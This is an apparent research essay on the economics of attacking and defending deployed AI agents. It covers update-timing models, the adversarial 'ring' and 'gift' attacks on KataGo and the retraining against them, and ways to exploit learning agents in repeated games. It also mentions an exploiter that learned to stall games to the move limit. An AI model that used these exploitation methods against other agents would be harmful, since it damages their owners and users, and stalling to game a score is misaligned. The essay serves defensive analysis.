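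The arithmetic is the same for one attacker who uses an exploit on ten victims, but the defense is harder to organize. If only one owner updates daily, the attacker can still make money from the other nine. All ten would have to update every 1.2 days, and each would prevent only its own losses. If each victim loses as much as the attacker gains from it, an update would be worthwhile for each owner only if it cost less than $1,200, instead of $12,000. A company that hosts one model for all its customers avoids this problem because a single update protects everyone.

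An owner who updates only after noticing an attack gives the attacker more time. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. If each use has a probability p of exposing the exploit, the exploit lasts for 1/p uses on average. Its value is the expected gain per use, minus any expected punishment, divided by p. Doubling p therefore halves the value.

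Their formula assumes that the fix arrives before the next use. If it takes w days, the attacker makes an expected

g/p + gnw

If each use earns $2 and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exposing the attack, the attacker expects to make $40,000 before detection (the first term). At 500 uses a day, a 20-day wait for the fix adds $20,000, and the total is just enough to cover F. At 5,000 uses a day, the attacker still expects $40,000 before detection but makes $200,000 while the owner prepares the fix. Scheduled updates limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack, so they would have helped Timber Hill.

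Frequent updates may also make attackers hurry. Rumen Iliev, who built a model with Robert Axelrod of when to use a cyber weapon, told ITPro in *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* that the less persistent a weapon is, the sooner an attacker should use it. Schechter and Smith consider a thief who attacks many targets at once, before anyone can issue a patch. If each added target raises the chance of losing all the loot by one percentage point, their formula implies that the thief should attack about 50 equally rich targets. Hurrying raises n, so the owner must update more often to remove the profit. An owner who calculates a safe interval from the current rate of attacks may therefore set it too long.

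### FlipIt

So far the owner has set a schedule and the attacker has responded to it. In *FlipIt*, a game devised by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), both sides choose how often to act. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any moment by paying for a move, but neither can see who has control until it moves. A player's benefit is the share of time it has control minus its average spending on moves. For a deployed agent, the defender's move is an update and the attacker's is a new working exploit.

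In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds disloyal insiders to the game, still starts from this version because it represents routine checks and keeps the formulas simple. Let the defender move every T days and the attacker every S days, with T no longer than S. Their moves cost k₀ and k₁, measured in days of control. The attacker moves during a given defender interval with probability T/S. It does so at a random point, so it then holds the resource for half the interval on average. The benefits are

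attacker: T/(2S) − k₁/S = (T/2 − k₁) / S

defender: 1 − T/(2S) − k₀/T

If T is less than 2k₁, the attacker loses money at any speed and does best to drop out. If T is more than 2k₁, it gains by moving more often. In equilibrium, when the defender has the cheaper move, T is exactly 2k₁ and the attacker makes nothing. The attacker's interval must also be one that gives the defender no reason to change T. Setting the derivative of the defender's benefit to zero gives

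S = T²/(2k₀) = 2k₁²/k₀

With these intervals, the attacker has control for k₀/(2k₁) of the time, and the defender's moves cost the same amount per unit of time. The defender's net benefit is therefore 1 − k₀/k₁.

Suppose control of a resource is worth $1,000 a day to both sides, an exploit costs $12,000 and an update costs $600, or 5% as much. The defender updates every 24 days and the attacker strikes every 480 days. The defender has control 97.5% of the time, spends 2.5% of the resource's value on updates and nets 95% of that value. The game is symmetric, so if the attacker's moves cost 5% as much as the defender's, the attacker would have control 97.5% of the time and net 95%, while the defender would net zero.

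A defender who can commit to an update schedule does a little better than in equilibrium. If it updates slightly more often than once every 24 days, the attacker drops out and the defender's net payoff is almost 0.975.

The limit is 24 days here, twice the 12 in the earlier calculation, because this attacker strikes at a random point and so loses half of each interval on average. An attacker who finds out when the last update happened can strike right after the next one and keep control for the whole interval, which brings the limit back to 12 days. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can counter this with exponentially distributed intervals, because the time since the last update then doesn't help predict the next one. If updates come every 24 days on average, an attacker using its best strategy has control 48% of the time, compared with nearly all the time against a fixed schedule.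 To remove the profit entirely, random updates would still have to come every 12 days on average. Random updates also lose their advantage if the attacker can tell at once that its exploit has stopped working, as it often could with an AI agent.

### When moves are slow, uncertain or incomplete

*Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) criticizes FlipIt for letting an attacker move at any time, for a constant cost, with certain success. In the paper's model, an attacker must first discover a weakness, which someone else may find and fix before the attacker uses it. The attacker can still gain by waiting if the defender is about to spend less. For instance, if a weakness has about a 1% chance of disappearing each day, it has a 74% chance of surviving for 30 days. Damage in the model is inversely proportional to defensive spending, so an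 attacker gains by waiting those 30 days if spending will fall by more than 26% by the end of them. Security professionals expected attackers to save up exploits this way before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014. The owner of an AI agent might invite the same behavior by announcing a date for the agent's last update.

Updates can fail too. If each update has a 50% chance of removing the exploit, the exploit lasts two update intervals on average. The owner then has to update every 6 days instead of every 12, which doubles the daily cost.

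*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) describes PLADD, a game in which the attacker succeeds after a random delay and can learn. The defender can regain control with a "take", which leaves the attacker's knowledge intact so that the next attack succeeds sooner, or with a "morph", which makes that knowledge useless. *Adaptive Learning Theory* (Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues, 2016) proposes using the game to study when to retrain machine-learning models.

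Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ days. Let α be the fixed cost of an attack and β its cost per day, both measured in the value of a day's control. The defender's break-even interval τ then satisfies

τ = (α + (1 + β)/λ) · (1 − e^(−λτ))

To match the earlier example, suppose a first attack takes 30 days on average and a later one 6 days, at $2,000 a day with no fixed cost, so the average costs are again $60,000 and $12,000. Solving the equation gives a break-even interval of 17 days with takes and 85 with morphs. These are longer than 12 and 60 because the attacker now loses time as well as money. A morph is worth using here only if it costs less than five times as much as a take. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues found that the cheapest way to deter an attacker can switch abruptly from no morphs to as many as possible.

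Even a perfect fix doesn't protect owners who haven't installed it. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If the same fraction of the remaining unpatched systems is patched each day, and 90% are patched after 180 days, an attacker can still earn as much after the patch's release as in 78 days against all the systems. In the example, that would be enough to cover F even if nobody had used the exploit before the release. This would affect downloadable agents such as KataGo much more than hosted ones.

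Attackers have taken advantage of this delay by reusing old exploits. Allodi and colleagues studied attacks that the security firm Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers by 2013. When a computer was attacked again, the attacker was more likely to use the same weakness than a new one until about 800 days had passed. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that the rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long people had known about the weakness. This fits the profit condition, since an attacker has no reason to pay for a new exploit while the old one still earns money. But the data come from a time when building an exploit took scarce human expertise, and attackers may replace exploits sooner now that AI can do much of that work.

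### Few weaknesses or many

All these calculations assume that the next exploit costs about as much as the last, which depends on how many weaknesses remain. If a victim starts with W weaknesses, all equally hard to find, and the owner has fixed j of them, finding another takes W/(W − j) times as much searching as at the start. With ten weaknesses, the cost doubles after five fixes and is ten times as high after nine, so the owner can update less and less often and eventually stop. With a million weaknesses, 10,000 fixes raise the attacker's cost by only 1%.

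Anderson (2001) describes the second situation in *Why Information Security is Hard*. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, finds about 10,000 bugs but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its assumptions.)

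Anderson suggests three things that could help the defender. First, it may be that only some bugs affect security, although an attacker can respond by recruiting more testers. Second, the defender can make the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Third, a single change, such as a new compiler that prevents a common type of memory error, may remove a whole class of bugs.

Evidence on whether software runs out of weaknesses is mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite Rescorla's study of 1,675 vulnerabilities, which found little or no sign of depletion. They also cite work by Ozment and Schechter showing that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking in the original code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

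AI has made the search for security bugs much cheaper. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find and fix 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more. Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. However, the 271 later finds show that the first search was far from complete, and a stronger model may find still more. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues instead that attackers keep a structural advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to deal with every combination of weaknesses.

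Anderson's example suggests that Mozilla could be right about a program that isn't changing. If AI lets both sides test a thousand times as much, the defender tests for 10 billion hours in the first year and misses only about 45 of the million bugs. If the defender fixes all the bugs it finds, the attacker would expect to find 0.045 bugs in the second year, compared with 1,000 if the defender had fixed nothing. The extra testing helps the defender more than the attacker here because the defender can find nearly all the bugs. But the defender has to fix almost a million bugs without adding new ones, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could add bugs faster than anyone can find them.

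Retraining a neural network is riskier than fixing a line of code because it can change the agent's behavior in situations unrelated to the original weakness. If each update creates about as many weaknesses as it removes, the attacker's search never gets more expensive, and the owner has to keep paying for updates as long as the agent is in use.

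## What retraining against exploiters achieved in game AIs

KataGo's developer began retraining it against the ring attack in December 2022, and some of the researchers who had found the attack kept testing the retrained versions. Tseng and colleagues report those tests along with two defenses of their own, one that alternated attack and defense for nine rounds and one that used a different type of neural network. All three defended programs nearly always beat the original exploiter but lost to newly trained ones. Still, repairing a known weakness took far fewer resources than finding a new one.

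### KataGo's training on ring positions

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the exploiter's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions. Two months into this training, KataGo's developer said in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's judgment of many such positions had changed dramatically and was still improving. He concluded that rings had come up too rarely in earlier self-play for the network to learn a general way of judging them.

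The retrained KataGo never lost to the original exploiter, but the researchers could adapt that exploiter to each new version, as the table shows. The cost in each row covers only the extra training, calculated from Tseng and colleagues' totals.

| KataGo version | Starting point for the attack | Extra GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original exploiter | 1,155 | 47% |
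| December 2023 | May 2023 attack | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | May 2023 attack | 293 | 75% |

After a year of repairs, the third attack took about a quarter as much compute to train as the second, even though its victim had trained on positions from the second attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second attack was slow to train because its curriculum was long and it happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. The third attack also won more games than the second against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits (35% versus 27%), so the weakness it exploited existed before the latest repair.

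Tseng and colleagues report that adapting the exploiter took 8% as much compute as the defense. They appear to be comparing the 1,448 GPU-days in the first and third rows with the roughly 18,400 that KataGo had used since it began training on ring positions. But nearly all of KataGo's GPU-days went into ordinary games. If 0.3% went into games that started with a ring, the defense took about 55 GPU-days, and adapting the exploiter took 26 times as much.

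KataGo's ordinary updates did little to stop the second attack, which worked on every network of the same design from March 2023 until KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training in February 2024. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. An owner who relies on frequent updates to deter attackers therefore has to check that the updates remove the exploit.

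### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an exploiter starting from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned to attack rings and could beat KataGo only when KataGo didn't search. After 1,865 GPU-days in total, about 6% of the victim's training compute, the new exploiter won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. That network is superhuman from about 64 visits.

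The new exploiter relied on the superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back. The rule made the recapture illegal, and the exploiter's supposedly dead group survived. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with the rule and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids.

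More search weakens this attack considerably, probably because the mistake becomes obvious within a few moves. After KataGo trained on examples of the attack, it won all 200 test games at 512 visits. The developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the ring training probably hadn't caused the weakness.

During training, this exploiter learned to drag games out, and at one point 59% of them reached the 900-move limit. The researchers worried that these games were ending in positions that counted as wins but would have become losses if play had continued. They fixed this by scoring unfinished games as worse than any ordinary defeat.

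### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer had mixed a small number of ring positions into ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues made their own defense more intensive. They started with the 2022 network and its exploiter, and repeated two steps:

1. They trained the victim until its win rate against the latest exploiter stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
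2. They froze the victim and trained the exploiter against it, starting with little search and increasing the number of visits.

With at least 16 visits, each new victim usually beat the latest exploiter and all the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. So the training didn't cycle between strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

Retraining also did not fully fix the victims. They quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits but rarely reached 100%. In the last round, the victim's win rate in training stayed around 97%, so an attacker would have needed about 33 games on average to win once.

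The ninth exploiter, trained after the final repair, won up to 90% of its games. It still won 59% when the victim had 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as the victim's, including compute inherited from earlier exploiters.

All nine exploiters attacked rings, varying the ring's size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a person, because the defense is always to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could do this nearly every time, whereas the network had to learn each variation almost separately.

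The defense also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final victim won only 34% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from.

### The cost of finding attacks

Across the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Each new attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, and each repair took between 8 and 85. The first repair took 61 GPU-days, but the victim's win rate had stopped rising after 14, so even the repairs may have used more compute than necessary.

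This seems to contradict the finding that attacks are cheap, but the two comparisons use different baselines. The final victim's training cost breaks down as follows:

| Part of the final victim's training | GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to play Go | 21,681 | 76.6% |
| Finding the original ring attack | 2,223 | 7.9% |
| Finding the next eight attacks | 4,110 | 14.5% |
| Retraining against all nine | 282 | 1.0% |

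The ninth exploiter's final round of training took 1,005 GPU-days. That is less than 4% of the total in the table, because most of the total went into training the victim to play Go. But it is nearly 12 times the compute used for the victim's last repair.

On average, finding a new attack took 568 GPU-days and repairing the weakness took 31. At the three-year rate used earlier for Google's V100 chips, that is about $15,200 for an attack and $840 for a repair, so a defender who learns of an attack from someone else pays only the $840. KataGo's developers have been in this position, because researchers and players found its weaknesses and reported them.

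A defender who has to find the attack first pays for both the search and the repair, about $16,000 in total. In the simple model of the previous section, if the victim loses what the attacker gains, deterrence is worth paying for only when an update costs less than adapting the exploit. An update costs much less than that when somebody else has found the attack, but slightly more when the defender has to find it. The gap is that small only if both sides would find the same attack, and with many weaknesses left, they might well find different ones.

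The compute needed to find attacks also limited the quality of the defense. From the fifth round on, Tseng and colleagues often didn't have enough compute to train exploiters against a deeply searching victim. In rounds five, six and eight, the exploiters trained only against victims using 32 visits or fewer, and they did poorly against victims that searched more, so the next victim had only a weak attack to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to find attacks with less compute, so that a defender could train against many more of them.

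### What became harder

The ninth exploiter had trained against earlier versions of the victim in every round, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more exploiters that had access only to the final victim.

The first started from the same early exploiter as the gift attack. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it beat the final victim in more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original exploiter had needed more training to do that against the 2022 network. After 1,401 GPU-days, under 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. The original exploiter, trained for about 1,200 GPU-days, had won 94% of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

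The second exploiter started from the finished ring exploiter and needed only 211 more GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096, and it stalled too. So the defense made the victim much harder for a new exploiter to beat when the victim searched deeply. An operator who runs the program with little search to save money would benefit much less.

These two failures don't show that deep search is safe, because the ninth exploiter won 42% of games at 65,536 visits after training against at most 512 visits. Further training might still help a stalled run, since the original exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict how much more training either new exploiter would need.

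Retraining also made the attacks harder for people to copy, though not impossible. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes attempts by Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten the older KataGo at 100,000 visits. He made the gift attack work against the December 2023 network when it played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the second ring attack at 512 visits. The third was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures. These numbers come from one skilled player who was still learning the attacks, so they are only a rough guide to how much the retraining helped.

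### A different kind of network

The third defense tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighboring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether stones are safe, and that this method might fail on a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly.

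The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. The original exploiter won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and the adapted exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also used the same methods to train a convolutional program as a control. The adapted exploiter beat that program too, so the weakness wasn't specific to transformers.

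Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and the weakness grew as they became stronger players. The transformer program misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where processing the whole board should be easier. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and they consider self-play a likely one. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would fix the problem. They also cite research in which a hybrid of the two network types was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

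### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since those tests. According to its training website, volunteers were still generating games for it in July 2026, and the project had added stronger networks in March and April. The run had produced 944 networks since November 2020. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, announces in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks. It says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it reports no test against ring attacks.

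Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to the May 2024 one, so their results don't show what it would take to exploit KataGo now. They did not attack the larger networks that KataGo also introduced that month, because their modified software would have needed more engineering work. An update can therefore delay attackers by breaking their tools, even if the weakness remains. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the developer, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

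KataGo also lost a match to a human in July 2026, but probably not because of an exploit. South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game badly and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead. This was ordinary strong play with a head start, so the match is weak evidence of how well the repairs worked.

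### Exploiters in training and repairs during play

DeepMind made exploiters part of the training of AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, whereas KataGo's developer dealt with them after they had appeared. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, with three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters trained only against the main agents, and the other six looked for weaknesses across the whole league.

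Each agent in AlphaStar's league trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so exploiters used 75% of the league's training hardware. In the nine-round Go defense, finding attacks accounted for about 22% of the final victim's total training compute. AlphaStar's developers devoted a much larger share to finding attacks, and did so while the main agents were still learning the game.

The league also periodically reset its exploiters to an earlier starting point, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses. In the Go experiment, each exploiter started from the previous one, which may be one reason they all kept attacking rings. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. That ranking measures its strength against people and doesn't show how much it would have cost to train a new exploiter against the finished agent.

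Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, used its opponents' play to find gaps in its strategy. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. *Superhuman AI for Heads-up No-limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains that its precomputed strategy covered only some of the possible bet sizes. When the professionals used others, Libratus at first treated them as similar bets it had already analyzed. Overnight, it computed responses to some of these bet sizes and added them to its strategy. It won the match by about 0.15 big blinds a hand.

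Preparing responses to every possible bet in advance would have taken far too much computation. Libratus had to fill only a few gaps because it waited to see which ones the professionals found. Each repair approximated equilibrium play after the new bet, so it also protected against tactics other than the one that had revealed the gap. KataGo's retraining had no such guarantee, and a slightly different ring of stones could still beat the retrained program.

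Waiting to repair a weakness lets the opponent exploit it in the meantime. Libratus could tolerate this because a day's play was a small part of a long match and no single hand could decide the result. An agent that can lose a large sum in one interaction would have to do more of the search for weaknesses in advance.

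## Exploiting agents that learn as they play

An attacker who knows a victim's update rule can work out the next version before it appears, even if the victim changes after every interaction. The update rule is itself a fixed policy whose choices depend on the history of play. The earlier estimates of how often a victim should update were based on the assumption that each update breaks the exploit until the attacker adapts it, which would make a victim that changes after every interaction the safest of all.

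Victims with memory can be very hard to exploit in the worst case, but those that use common learning rules are easier because they reduce the history to a few running totals. After 100 rounds of a two-action game, an opponent could have played any of 2^100 sequences, but a victim that only counts how often the opponent played each action can be in just 101 states.

### Matching pennies against a player who counts

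In this version of matching pennies, the victim scores a point if the two coins match, and the exploiter scores one if they don't. The victim plays whichever side the exploiter has shown more often and tosses its coin if the counts are equal. The exploiter keeps the same counts and, when they differ, plays the side it has shown less often.

| Round | Heads and tails shown so far | Victim plays | Exploiter plays | Exploiter wins |
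|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Coin toss | Heads | Half the time |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Heads | Tails | Always |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Coin toss | Heads | Half the time |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | Heads | Tails | Always |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Coin toss | Heads | Half the time |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | Heads | Tails | Always |

The exploiter wins 75% of rounds overall. The victim can't detect the exploitation from its counts, because the exploiter shows heads exactly half the time. If the victim broke ties by a fixed rule, such as always playing heads, the exploiter could win every round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) points out that this is true of any deterministic learner, since an opponent can simulate it.

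Game theorists call the victim's rule fictitious play or follow-the-leader. According to Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It fails against an opponent who chooses moves to exploit it.

The exploiter may not need to know the game. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, consider a victim that always plays the best reply to the exploiter's previous move. The exploiter tries each of n actions once and notes the replies, which show which action beats each one. It then wins every round after the first n + 1, so rock-paper-scissors takes four rounds of preparation, even if the exploiter is never told who won them.

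### Regret

A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. If the exploiter plays a(t) and the victim b(t) in round t, and u is the victim's payoff, then

regret = max over b of Σ u(a(t), b) − Σ u(a(t), b(t))

In the table, the victim would have won three rounds by playing heads throughout. It actually wins 1.5 on average, so its regret is 1.5 after six rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. Under a no-regret rule, average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever the opponent does. Only a randomized rule can guarantee this, because an opponent can make a deterministic rule lose every round.

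A standard no-regret rule called exponential weights plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(ηU). Here U is the total that the action would have earned so far, and η is the step size, which sets how strongly the victim reacts. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a well-chosen step size, Hartline gives a limit on total regret over n rounds of

2√(n · ln k)

For matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, that is about 167 points. An exploiter can therefore expect at most 5,167 points against this victim, compared with 7,500 against the victim that keeps counts.

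The limit on the victim's regret also limits how much the exploiter can win, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Whatever mix of moves the exploiter uses over the whole match, some single action would have earned the victim at least its equilibrium payoff, so the victim falls short of that payoff by no more than its regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use this argument to show that a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game loses almost nothing per round, relative to its equilibrium payoff, against any opponent.

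How much an exploiter can gain from a learning agent depends partly on the size of the agent's updates. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies an exploiter who knows both the game and the victim's learning rule. If the victim updates in small steps, it takes longer to abandon bad actions, and the exploiter profits from the delay. If it updates in large steps, the exploiter can steer it by alternating between moves. With the best intermediate step size, the exploiter's total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long only doubles the gain.

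### Selling to a buyer who learns

Low regret protects a learner much less when the game isn't zero-sum. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies. The buyer uses a mean-based learning rule, which rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based. The setting resembles search advertising, and the paper cites research that found bidding on Bing largely consistent with no-regret learning.

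In their example, the item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller $0.25 a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller lets the buyer either bid $1 or stay out. For 600 rounds, a $1 bid wins the item for free, and after that the buyer has to pay the full $1. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value:

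| Value of the item | Gain per free purchase | Loss per paid purchase | Buyer stops after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.75 | 800 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1,200 |
| $1 | $1 | $0 | 1,200 |

The seller collects $200 between rounds 601 and 800, then another $200 from the remaining rounds, in half of which the buyer still bids. The total is $400, a third more than the best fixed price earns. The seller can take nearly all of the item's average value, $600 here, by adding more bidding options and carefully timing when each is free and when it is expensive. The buyer keeps overpaying because its early gains still make bidding look at least as good as staying out.

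This scheme needs a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth. The seller can still make $350 from a buyer that never overbids by introducing a lower price partway through. Braverman and colleagues also design a learning rule that stops the exploitation entirely. It makes the buyer compare its results with those it would have gotten by acting as if the item were worth less. The $0.50 buyer would then notice that it would have done better by acting like the $0.25 buyer, which quits at round 800.

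The seller also has to know roughly how long the buyer will stay. The scheme's total earnings stay below what the fixed price would have earned until round 800, so the seller loses out if the buyer leaves or erases its totals before then. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes similar research on contracts, in which uncertainty about the length of the interaction can reduce the exploiter's advantage. Erasing the totals on a known date would protect the buyer less, because the seller could fit a shorter cycle of free and expensive rounds before that date.

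### Swap regret

Deng and colleagues compare the exploiter's winnings with its Stackelberg value. This is the most it could average by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the victim choose its best reply. Against a no-regret learner, an exploiter can get roughly this much in almost any game, simply by playing that mix. They give a game in which it can get more, shown here with the exploiter's payoff first and one small payoff set to 0.01:

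| | Victim: Left | Victim: Middle | Victim: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter: Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. If the exploiter announces Bottom more than half the time, the victim replies with Middle, and otherwise no reply gives the exploiter a positive average. But suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a victim that picks the action with the best total so far. Ignoring ties, the match goes as follows:

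| Rounds | Exploiter plays | Victim plays | Totals afterward for Left, Middle, Right | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 5, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0, −495, 0 | 0 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −495, 0, 0 | 990 |

The victim's regret is zero because it earned zero points overall and no single action, played in every round, would have earned more. Yet the exploiter played Bottom in all 495 rounds when the victim played Right, and playing Middle in those rounds would have earned the victim 495 points. The victim missed this because Middle had built up a poor total in the first half.

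Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. For each action, it compares the victim's payoff in the rounds where the victim played that action with what the best replacement would have earned in those rounds. The victim's swap regret here is 495. Under a no-swap-regret rule, average swap regret per round shrinks toward zero. A standard conversion can turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

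Against a victim with low swap regret, the exploiter can't average more than its Stackelberg value for long. Suppose we group the rounds by the victim's action. Within each group, the victim's action was close to the best reply to the exploiter's mix of moves, so the exploiter did about as well as if it had announced that mix in advance. By definition, announcing a mix earns at most the Stackelberg value, so the average over all the groups can't exceed that value either. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that any learner without low swap regret can be exploited in some game.

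The cap equals what the exploiter could get by announcing a fixed strategy, which may still be bad for the victim. The cap can also take a long time to apply. In one of Hartline's examples, the victim loses only a small amount ε by playing an action that gives the exploiter 1 point instead of 0. If ε is 0.01, the victim's average regret has to fall well below 0.01 before the cap limits the exploiter much.

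### Learners whose rule is unknown

An exploiter does not always need to know the victim's exact learning rule. The Top-then-Bottom strategy works against any mean-based learner. If the victim is deterministic and the exploiter has a list of candidate rules, the exploiter can predict each move by majority vote and then discard the rules that predicted wrongly. In a known game with two actions, each mistaken prediction eliminates at least half the list, so an exploiter starting with 1,000 candidates makes at most nine mistakes.

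Randomized victims take longer to identify. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the victim follows one of F known rules and responds only to how often the exploiter used each action in the last m rounds. The exploiter prepares a good sequence of moves for each rule, tries the sequences, and gradually favors whichever earns the most. Over T rounds, it earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount on the order of √(FmT) + m. The proof also requires an action that gives both players nothing, which the exploiter repeats to clear the victim's memory.

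An exploiter that knows only that its victim is a no-regret learner may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers an exploiter that doesn't know which of two sets of payoffs its victim has. Whatever method the exploiter uses, some no-regret victim can keep it well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two cases. If the exploiter knows more about how the victim updates, such as its step sizes, it can often infer the victim's payoffs and then steer it.

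Finding the best possible attack can also take too much computation. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal attack against exponential weights in every game, unless P = NP. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for follow-the-leader, even in zero-sum games. These results offer little protection in small games, where an exact method from the same paper takes about 8 million steps for two actions a side and 1,000 rounds. With ten actions a side, it takes about 10^33 steps. But an attacker only needs a profitable strategy, which can be much easier to find than the best one.

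### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a different way to exploit a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), an extortioner can enforce

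x − 1 = χ · (y − 1)

where x is its own average score, y is the victim's, and χ is at least 1. The following rule does this for χ = 3:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from last round | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
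| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

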